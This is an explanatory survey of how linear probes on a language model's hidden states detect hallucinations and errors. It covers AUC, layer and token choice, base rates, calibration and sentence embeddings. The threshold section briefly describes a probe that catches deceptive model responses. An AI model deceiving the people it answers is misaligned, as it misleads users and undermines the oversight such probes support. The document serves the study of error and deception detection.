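# Detecting Errors from a Language Model's Internal Correctness Signals, and How Far to Trust Them

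## Hidden states, probes and what a correctness score can mean

Error detection from internal signals is a family of methods for finding a language model's wrong answers from the numbers the model computes while producing them. The methods do not need an outside source or depend on how confident the answer sounds. They rely on the empirical finding that these numbers often differ between correct and incorrect text, and that a small classifier can learn the difference from labelled examples.

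*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) includes a long legal text, full of names, dates and places, in which a language model wrote that something had happened "at his residence in San Diego". The detail was a hallucination, a fluent but factually incorrect output. A small classifier flagged it using only the model's internal numbers, with no access to the web.

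The classifier could succeed in this way because the model had, in effect, compared the phrase with stored facts about the case, or just because the phrase was unlike anything common in the model's training text. Much of the research on these detectors is an attempt to tell these two explanations apart.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. A number can also be split into several tokens. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) note in *The Validation Gap* that the Qwen-2.5 models encode 13 as two tokens, one for each digit.

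A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model used in some of the early experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states.

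How accurately a classifier can predict errors from a model's hidden states depends on which layer they come from. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, sums such as "327+471" and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. They trained classifiers to predict from that state whether the first digit of the answer would be right. The classifiers did little better than chance with hidden states from early layers, but most exceeded 90% accuracy with those from late layers, on a set of sums where the model got half wrong.

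After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into an output probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, and perplexity corrects that figure for length:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has a probability of 1/64 and a perplexity of 4, which means that each token was, on average, as unexpected as a draw from four equally likely ones. Text with higher perplexity is more unusual.

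A true sentence can be less probable to a language model than a false one. The first version of *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), an influential early paper, shows this with three sentences. OPT-6.7b gives the true sentence "Vaduz is a city in Liechtenstein" a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹², and gives the false "Vaduz is a city in Belgium" a lower one, 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. But "Triesenberg is a city in Liechtenstein", which is also true, gets only 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The rarity of the word "Triesenberg" alone makes this sentence about 20,000 times less probable than the false one.

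An encoder reads a whole text at once and can return a sentence embedding, a single vector that represents a sentence or passage. Search systems compare these embeddings to find texts with similar meanings. A text generator's hidden state, by contrast, depends only on the text so far and helps predict what comes next. A correctness signal found in one kind of vector may therefore be absent from the other.

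### Probes and where the idea came from

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, here correctness, from hidden states or embeddings, usually without changing the language model. The simplest kind is linear:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until correct examples tend to score high and incorrect ones low. The probe becomes an error detector when we set a threshold and treat answers that score below it as suspect.

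Researchers keep probes small because a large classifier might learn to solve the task itself, and its success would then reveal little about the language model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives this as its reason for using linear probes. Sun and colleagues, who also used somewhat larger probes, checked directly for this problem. They could read the two numbers to be added almost perfectly from the model's fifth layer, but could read the sum only from much deeper layers. If a probe had been doing the addition itself, it should have been able to produce the sum from layer five.

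The idea grew out of work on whether models can judge their own answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer, asked them whether it was true, and used the probability of the option "True" as a score. They also added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. Because this training changed the whole model, the extra output was not strictly a probe. In the revised version of *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) left the model unchanged. They trained a classifier on true and false statements from five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. It averaged 71% accuracy with hidden states from OPT-6.7b and 83% with those from Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give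 50%. The same classifier reached only 54% with sentence embeddings from BERT, an encoder. Despite its title, the paper tests the detection of errors (false statements) rather than lies (statements that contradict what the model itself represents as true).

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels altogether. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and looked for a probe whose scores p⁺ and p⁻ for the two statements minimised

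[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy also held up when the prompt contained wrongly answered questions, which cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's weakness is that it assumes the formula picks out truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) objects that once the difference between the words "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. Training with labels does not remove that concern, and later probes trained this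 way had other problems, for instance on negated statements.

### AUC, worked by hand

Most of this research reports results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The five statements below come from a longer list in which Azaria and Mitchell give each sentence's probability and their probe's score.

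| Statement | Correct? | Sentence probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | yes | 2.89 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.988 |
| The world is round and rotates | yes | 2.96 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.619 |
| Kevin Durant is a basketeer | yes | 5.78 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.047 |
| Jennifer Aniston is not an actress | no | 1.14 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.083 |
| The Earth is flat | no | 5.27 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.034 |

Three correct and two incorrect statements make six pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the correct statement scores higher. The correct statements with probe scores of 0.988 and 0.619 score higher than both incorrect ones, so four pairs are ranked correctly. The sentence with the rare word "basketeer" scores higher than "The Earth is flat" but lower than the statement about Jennifer Aniston, which adds a fifth. Five pairs out of six give an AUC of 0.83. Sentence probabilities rank only two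 of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.33, which is worse than guessing, because "The Earth is flat" is the most probable sentence of the five. Five statements are far too few to rate either method. On real data, the linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 reached an AUC of 0.87 on long texts, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge.

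AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when every yes-or-no decision based on those scores is the same. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet its output margin, the difference between its scores for the words YES and NO, was usually larger for the valid conclusions than for the invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. A probe on the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964.

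### Four properties behind one score

A probe learns whatever separates the correct examples from the incorrect ones in its training set, which may not be correctness. It may detect whether the text is well formed, meaning grammatical, complete and self-consistent, or whether it is plausible, meaning that it looks likely on its own, without the material needed to check it. It may also detect whether the model is recalling an association stored during training, or whether the model's computation checked the answer against the premises, the calculation or the facts.

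The equation "5 + 8 = 16" is well formed, and 16 is a plausible size for the sum of two single digits, so only doing the addition exposes the error. Bertolazzi and colleagues put equations like this into short word problems and asked four small models whether each solution was valid. In some problems, the rest of the text contradicted the equation by concluding that Jane has 13 apples. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of these cases correctly, but only 12% when the text repeated the mistake and said Jane has 16. Yet the model gave the right sum every time when it had to complete the equation itself. Its verdict depended mostly on whether two numbers in the text matched, which is a property of form. A probe could pick up the same property and appear to check sums on any test set where wrong answers happen to contradict the surrounding text.

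If a correctness score tracks recall rather than truth, it should do poorly on errors that draw on stored knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago". Obama and Chicago often occur together in training text, and the same association produces the correct statement that Obama studied in Chicago. The paper contrasts this with a model giving Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, an obscure person about whom it has no stored knowledge to draw on. Results for Llama 3 8B fit the expectation. Detectors told errors of the Portland kind from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but for errors of the Chicago kind the AUC was 0.48 to 0.69, at worst no better than guessing.

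In ordinary text these properties mostly occur together, because common true statements tend to be well formed, plausible and stored in the model. A score can therefore look like a measure of truth when it is high only because the text resembles common training text, whether or not it is correct. Azaria and Mitchell's probe labelled about 70% of the model's own statements true when fewer than half were, and they remarked that it might be accepting any sentence that seemed plausible. But the probe gave a score of only 0.034 to "The Earth is flat", the most probable sentence in their list. Raw word frequency cannot explain that score, though the training text presumably also contains many rebuttals of the claim, and these might explain it.

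### A test for verification

Verification here means that the score tracks correctness even when plausibility gives no clue. The test is to vary correctness while holding plausibility fixed and see whether the score changes.

One way to test whether a probe detects more than plausibility is to use foils, which are incorrect answers built to closely resemble the correct one. Villuri and colleagues made some of theirs by swapping the roles in a true conclusion, so that the foil was a grammatical sentence with the same words. With the premises in the input, a probe separated true conclusions from these foils with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.592 for a probe on the same model without the premises. Most of the signal therefore depended on the premises, which are needed to check the conclusion, although there were only 46 such foils. When the foils were made by negating the conclusion, the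 probe reached 0.933 even without the premises, so a detector tested only on negated sentences could score very well on plausibility alone.

The same researchers also built a task in which plausibility cannot help. Each statement gives an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so the coordinates alone can't show that a statement is false, and a probe without the path scores exactly 0.500. With the path, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.704 for two or three moves and 0.581 for four to six. This is modest evidence of real checking, and the evidence weakens as the calculation becomes too long for the model.

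Even when the answers are matched for plausibility, a probe can exploit differences between the questions. Suppose a test set mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model will get most of the older ones right and the newer ones wrong, so a probe can score well by detecting the date in the question. To control for this, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong. It also trains a second classifier only on features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. Only the amount by which a probe beats that classifier counts as evidence of information inside the model.

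## How an error detector is built and how its alarms are judged

To build an error detector, researchers have a model answer many questions, label each answer as correct or incorrect, and train a probe on hidden states from those answers. The detector raises an alarm when the probe's score crosses a threshold. Choices at each step affect the detector's accuracy. An alarm's value depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on that accuracy.

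### Collecting and labelling answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in detail in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They used two Mistral and two Llama 3 models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ten datasets covering topics such as trivia, arithmetic, film casts and movie reviews. Most datasets supplied 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing. The models answered in free text, as they would in ordinary use, and chose the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding).

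An answer counted as correct if the known right answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. The researchers checked this rule by hand and found it accurate almost everywhere. On a set of real Google queries it rejected some correct answers, so there they had a language model compare each answer with the reference. They left out refusals. A faulty labelling rule can create a signal unrelated to correctness.

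An easier option is to have the model read ready-made correct and incorrect texts. This gives researchers as many errors as they want, but those errors may not resemble the model's own.

### Whether a detector can learn without labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that in an idealised setting a detector usually can't learn to identify errors from correct examples alone. Learning this way would be useful because correct text is plentiful and labelled errors are expensive.

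This setting has a list of sets of statements, each describing one way the world might be. One of them, K, contains exactly the true statements, but the detector is not told which one. An adversary shows it the members of K one at a time, in any order. The detector can check whether a statement belongs to any given set on the list, and whether the model can produce it. Let G be the set of all statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. After each example, the detector outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

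An invented case shows how true examples alone can be insufficient for detecting hallucinations. Suppose the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model produces all of them. The adversary shows the detector statement 1 over and over. Since this may be the only true statement, the detector must eventually report that the model hallucinates. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector reports this again, then statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement is eventually shown as a true example, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector reports infinitely many times that it does.

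Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector exists exactly when a learner could work out from the same examples which set is K. This problem, called language identification in the limit, dates from the 1960s, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that very few lists of sets allow it. Given such a learner, the detector compares more and more of the model's statements with K once the learner has settled on it. Conversely, given a detector, the learner first discards every set that lacks one of the examples. This never removes a set that contains all of K plus some falsehoods, so the learner also runs the detector on each remaining set as if that set were a model's output. The detector eventually flags the sets with falsehoods, and the first set on the list to pass both tests is K.

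The paper illustrates the result with a list in which the i-th set holds all multiples of i, and states that no detector exists for this list. This appears to be a mistake, though the theorem does not depend on the example. A learner that always guesses "the multiples of the smallest number seen so far" will be right as soon as the smallest member of K appears.

Labelled errors reverse the result for every list. Now the adversary must eventually show every possible statement, labelled true or false, and the detector checks whether the model would produce any of the false ones. If the model hallucinates at all, the adversary will eventually show one of its false statements.

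These theorems assume that every statement is plainly true or false, that the examples and labels contain no mistakes, that computing power and time are unlimited, and that the model works without prompts. Karbasi and colleagues point out that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, since real detection is harder. But they weaken the positive one, because the detector can wait until every falsehood has appeared with a label, and so never has to generalise. How many labelled errors a real detector needs, and how much label noise it can tolerate, remain open questions. The detector in the theorems also judges the model as a whole, without access to its hidden states. A probe has more information and an easier task, so the negative result does not rule out label-free methods such as the one by Burns and colleagues. It is still a reason to include labelled errors in training when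 they are available.

### Choosing a token and a layer

Most probes use only one of the model's many hidden states, so researchers have to choose a token and a layer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes two common settings for reading the model: before it generates an answer, and near the end of the finished answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead averages hidden states over all tokens of the response. It leaves out the question and the source passage because faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage share those tokens.

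Orgad and colleagues read the hidden state at the exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if changed, would alter whether the response is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens in "Hartford". They searched each response for the known right answer, and if it was absent, they asked a language model up to five times to extract the short answer. They dropped responses where extraction failed, because a missing answer could otherwise have become a sign of error. In a trial with 1,000 trivia questions per model, the models extracted the exact answer from 95% to 99% of their own responses.

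The table gives AUC for one of the four models, Mistral-7b-instruct. The "lowest answer score" column uses no probe, only the smallest of the model's raw output scores for the exact answer tokens.

| Dataset | Lowest answer score | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token of response | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (Math) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
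| Multi-step facts (HotpotQA) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA with source passages | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Pronouns and gender bias (Winobias) | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Pronouns and common sense (Winogrande) | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Film casts (Movies) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (NLI) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
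| Google queries with source passages | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised AUC on every dataset, by 0.18 for arithmetic and 0.14 for trivia but only 0.04 for the Google queries. The signal was strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again more weakly at the end. A likely reason is that a hidden state mainly helps to predict the next token. By the time the model is describing Hartford as an iconic city, the hidden state may have lost much of what the model computed about the choice of city.

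At the end of the question there is no answer to check yet, so the probe can only be predicting whether the model will get the question right. For film reviews and Google queries, this prediction was almost as good as the final score, so a detector there may do little more than recognise hard questions. For arithmetic, AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.92 once the answer was written. The extra signal must concern that particular answer, and could come from the model checking it or from a trace of how uncertain the calculation was.

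Probes do not always beat simpler scores. On trivia questions with the base version of Mistral, which has had no training to follow instructions, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens gave an AUC of 0.85, while the probe gave 0.84.

The layer must also be chosen without using the test data. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) used cross-validation, splitting the training data into five parts, training on four and scoring each layer on the fifth, in rotation. The best layer was the 14th for a Llama model, the 16th for Mistral and the 18th for Qwen. Always using the middle layer gave an average AUC of 0.941. Averaging the probes from the five best-scoring layers gave 0.954, slightly above the 0.952 from the single layer that was best in hindsight.

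### Fitting the classifier

Most of these detectors use logistic regression, the linear probe with the formula σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If sᵢ is the score for answer i, and zᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, training looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [zᵢ log sᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − sᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises low scores for correct answers and high scores for incorrect ones, most heavily when the score is extreme and wrong. The λ term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights trained on a few thousand examples can fit patterns that appear in the training set only by chance.

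A simpler method needs no optimisation. It averages the hidden states of the correct answers (μ⁺) and of the incorrect ones (μ⁻), and uses the difference as its direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, score = θ · h

The difference of means can leave out useful information, as an invented hidden state with only two numbers shows. Let the first number be c + n and the second n, where c is +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and n is noise that averages zero, such as an effect of the topic. The difference of means is (2, 0), which gives the second number no weight. A correct answer with n = −2 then scores −2, while an incorrect one with n = +2 scores higher, at +2. Logistic regression can learn the weights (1, −1), which subtract the noise and leave c.

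Real hidden states behave somewhat like this. Lee and colleagues tested three models on three datasets of paired texts, one factual and one hallucinated. The difference of means reached an average AUC of 0.834, and logistic regression reached 0.952. When they removed the difference-of-means direction from the hidden states, AUC fell to 0.499, as it would in the invented case if only the noise were left. Correcting the direction for correlations between the numbers (using Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance within each class) raised AUC to 0.920, which closed about 73% of the gap between the difference of means and logistic regression. These results apply to paired texts, and the researchers do not claim they hold for answers a model writes freely.

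More complicated classifiers perform little better than linear probes. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), small neural networks came within 0.01 AUC of linear probes in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Linear probes also need little computation. The one in *Grounding Probes* multiplies two vectors once, in under half a millisecond, so running the language model takes nearly all the time.

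### Testing the probe and setting a threshold

The test set should contain questions that were not in the probe's training data, and it should let evaluators rule out obvious shortcuts. Lee and colleagues, for example, checked whether answer length alone could separate their factual and hallucinated texts, and found AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.61.

The choice of threshold then determines how many false alarms the detector raises. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) illustrates this with a deception probe that reproduces earlier work. The researchers scored 1,000 ordinary responses and set the threshold so that 1% of them would raise an alarm. With that threshold, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses. Its AUC was 0.963. The same method works for detecting errors, with correct answers in place of the ordinary responses. The 1% false alarm rate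 holds only as long as later answers resemble those used to set the threshold.

### Weak transfer between tasks

Orgad and colleagues next trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness, whereas earlier work had claimed that models encode truth in one universal way. Most AUCs were above 0.5, which seemed to support the earlier claim, but the measure also counted a probe as successful if it ranked the answers in reverse, which raised some scores. When the researchers subtracted the AUC of the lowest answer score, which needs no training, most of the probes' advantage disappeared. Some transfer remained between tasks that need similar skills, such as the three sets of factual questions or the sets that test common sense.

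Later results are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained only on simple statements also worked well on logical variations, such as negation, and on short question answering, but only in the more capable models it tested.

Successful transfer also doesn't show what the probe has learned. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question and asked the same model whether it believed each one. The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejected and incorrect answers that it accepted. A probe that detects correctness should score the rejected correct answers higher than the accepted incorrect ones.

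Lu computed a difference-of-means direction from correctness labels alone, on either maths problems or questions about film actors, and applied it to the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to rank incorrect answers that the model accepted above correct answers that it rejected. The hidden states came from the last token of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it. The part of the signal that carries over between subjects therefore seems to follow the model's own assessment, which may rest on plausibility as easily as on checking. Lu used only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, and only confident judgements, so the study does not show how often a model's judgement conflicts with correctness in ordinary use.

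### When the model encodes the right answer but writes a wrong one

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe scored highest. For Mistral-7b-instruct, this raised accuracy on trivia from 63% with greedy decoding to 71%, and on arithmetic from 55% to 70%. Choosing the most frequent answer instead gave 67% on trivia and 57% on arithmetic.

The largest gains came on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but produced the right one at least once. On trivia questions of this kind, greedy decoding was right 11% of the time and the probe 53%. On arithmetic, greedy decoding was right 10% of the time and the probe 82%. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, only once, but the probe gave Blaenavon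 the highest score.

A signal that only followed the model's preferred output would have picked Caerleon, so this result is evidence against the simplest explanation based on answer frequency. It doesn't show that the model checked anything, since a weak stored association between Blaenavon and the heritage list would be enough to produce it. The probe also sometimes did worse than simpler methods. On trivia questions that the model usually got right, the probe chose correctly 89% of the time, while the most frequent answer was correct 99% of the time. With the base version of Mistral, the probe's overall accuracy on trivia was 62%, slightly below greedy decoding.

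*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to define hidden knowledge. It pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and measures a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is hidden if a score based on the model's hidden states ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities. A probe cannot rank more pairs correctly by recognising hard questions, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question. This removes the ambiguity in the end-of-question results.

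Researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on subjects such as spouses and record labels. On average over three models, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The output-based scores included the model's probability of calling the answer true, so the probe picked up information beyond the model's stated judgment. In 56% of questions all 1,000 samples were wrong, and the researchers added the right answer by hand. In 9% of questions the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though it did not appear in any of the model's 1,000 samples.

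These findings are compatible with Lu's, because a signal can rank answers better than the model's writing habits do and still rank the wrong answer higher when the model's assessment is confident but wrong.

### True, false and neither

The probes so far sort every answer into two classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this approach rests on three flawed assumptions:

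- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis.** If they were, weak support for a statement would imply strong support for its negation. But a model may have no information about either, and a two-class probe must still call the statement true or false.
- **Labels based on the facts match what the model has learned.** "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never met the name Bissau has no basis for treating it as false. A probe trained on such labels may reflect the researchers' knowledge more than the model's.
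- **The signal sits at the last token.** In "Boston is in the US." this would be the full stop, although the claim is complete before it.

The sAwMIL method (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning) adds a third class, "neither", to true and false, for statements about which the model has no information. To get clear examples of this class, the researchers invented names and removed any that turned out to exist, producing sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The true and false statements concern cities, medicines and word meanings.

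Multiple-instance learning selects which tokens to train the detector on. It treats a sentence as a bag of tokens with a single label, which is positive if at least one token carries the signal. First, a linear classifier is trained to find the most informative tokens in the positive bags. The method then relabels a token as positive only if it is among the highest-scoring and belongs to the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". An ordinary linear classifier is then trained on the relabelled tokens. The method does this separately for true, false and neither, and combines the three outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.

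Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a decision about whether to answer at all. For each possible label y it computes

score(y) = [1 − (p_y − highest probability among the other labels)] / 2

so that a lower score means a better fit. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The scores are then 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80. The method compares them with the scores of the correct labels in a separate calibration set, and keeps each label unless it fits worse than about 90% of those. If the cutoff falls at 0.6, only "true" remains and the probe gives that verdict. At 0.78, "true" and "false" both remain and the probe abstains. It also abstains if no label remains.

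If new statements come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time, on average over the data. The share of verdicts that are right can be lower. Suppose two labels remain for 60 of 100 statements, always including the correct one, and a single label remains for the other 40, which is correct 30 times. The coverage is 90%, but only 75% of the 40 single-label verdicts are right.

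Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-class probes with conformal prediction often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. In 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, sAwMIL outperformed a comparable three-class probe trained on the last token. sAwMIL's directions for true and false were also far from exact opposites, scoring 1.93 on a measure that would be 1 for a single axis and 2 for two fully independent ones.

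The fix for mismatched labels is only partial, since the labels "true" and "false" still come from reference databases. A probe could also recognise statements in the third class by their unusual names, such as "Staakess" and "Marbate", and so rely on a frequency-driven signal. The researchers recommend further tests with more natural examples of missing knowledge.

### What an alarm is worth

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that point to real errors, and it depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 10% of correct answers, and a model gives 1,000 answers. If 50 are wrong, the detector raises 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so its precision is 30%. If 300 are wrong, it raises 240 true alarms and 70 false ones, so its precision is 77%.

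The general formula follows from the same count. Let b be the base rate, r the share of errors caught and f the share of correct answers falsely flagged. Of N answers, Nb are wrong and the detector flags Nbr of them. The other N(1 − b) are correct and it flags N(1 − b)f of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms removes N:

precision = br / [br + (1 − b)f]

The ratio of true to false alarms is b/(1 − b) multiplied by r/f, where b is the base rate (the share of answers that are wrong), r is the share of wrong answers the detector flags, and f is the share of correct answers it flags. Here r/f is 8, so true alarms outnumber false ones only when more than one answer in nine is wrong. When a model improves, b falls and the same detector's alarms become less reliable, even if r and f stay the same.

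Many experiments use test sets in which half the answers are wrong, which makes precision look high. The table shows the same detector at three base rates. The last two columns show what happens if a user discards every flagged answer.

| Errors per 1,000 answers | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Share of answers kept | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
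| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% | 69% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 55% | 18.2% |

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms matters most. A detector that matched the deception probe above, catching 86.7% of errors with a 1% false alarm rate, would have a precision of 82% if 50 of 1,000 outputs were errors. Small differences in AUC can also matter. Lee and colleagues report that raising AUC from 0.941 to 0.954 removed 15% to 20% of false alarms when the detector had to catch 90% of hallucinations.

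### Selective answering and calibration

The last two columns of the table describe selective answering, in which a system gives only the answers it does not flag. With 50 errors per 1,000, discarding the flagged answers cuts the error rate from 5% to 1.2%, but it also discards 95 correct answers. In symbols, the error rate among the answers kept is

b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Each threshold gives a share of answers kept and an error rate among those answers. Plotting the error rate against the share kept for all thresholds gives a curve that ends at the base error rate, where the system keeps every answer. If the scores carry no information, the curve is flat on average, because discarding answers at random leaves the error rate unchanged. If the scores rank answers perfectly, the error rate stays at zero until the system has kept every correct answer. A fair comparison of two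 detectors uses the same share kept, because any useful detector can lower its error rate by keeping fewer answers.

Selective answering needs only a good ranking. Reading a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the answer is correct also requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value. AUC does not measure calibration, since dividing every score by ten turns 0.8 into 0.08 but leaves AUC unchanged.

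Passing a score through σ puts it between 0 and 1 but does not make it a probability. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model has only weak support for a statement or that the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones in that region.

A probe calibrated on its training data can become miscalibrated when the base rate of errors changes. Suppose half the training answers were wrong, but only 5% are wrong in use. If the hidden states of correct answers and of incorrect answers are each distributed as before, the odds of error must be multiplied by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. A score that meant a 50% chance of error in training now means 5%, and one that meant 90% now means about 32%. The same change can make a threshold unsuitable, including the cutoff between YES and NO in the model's own output. The remedy is to label a sample of answers from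 actual use and set both the threshold and the probabilities from it.

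## Correctness signals in sentence embeddings

Probes on sentence embeddings can separate some kinds of correct and incorrect text. An encoder turns finished text into a vector and never has to answer a question, so it isn't obvious why its vectors would carry information about correctness. A 2025 project found this separation in SONAR, a model Meta built for translation, but SONAR's design limits what the result can mean.

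### How SONAR compresses a sentence

SONAR is a text autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a sentence into a single vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into text, in the same language or another. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot built it (*SONAR*, 2023) from an existing Meta translation model with a 24-layer encoder and a 24-layer decoder. SONAR averages the hidden states of the source sentence's tokens into one vector, and its decoder uses only that vector, whereas the decoder in an ordinary translation model can draw on every token's hidden state. The vector has 1,024 numbers however long the sentence is, according to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024).

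Training minimises a weighted sum:

L = L_translation + 0.1 × L_distance + 0.01 × L_denoising

L_translation is low when the decoder gives a high probability to the reference translation. L_distance is the mean squared difference between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, so minimizing it brings the two embeddings closer together. L_denoising is low when the decoder restores a sentence from a corrupted copy.

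Reconstruction gets a small weight in training because it competes with translation. When the designers gave full weight to copying sentences, the reconstructions scored almost 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text that runs from 0 to 100, but the model no longer placed translations close together. The designers tested this by having the model pick out a sentence's translation from a set that included near-copies with a changed number, name or causal relation. The error rate was 19.6% for a version trained only to translate and 65.7% with copying added. The final SONAR had an error rate of 15.2% and a reconstruction score of 32, or 42 after extra training of the decoder. It often paraphrases. In one long sentence about a professor of medicine, it changed "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages".

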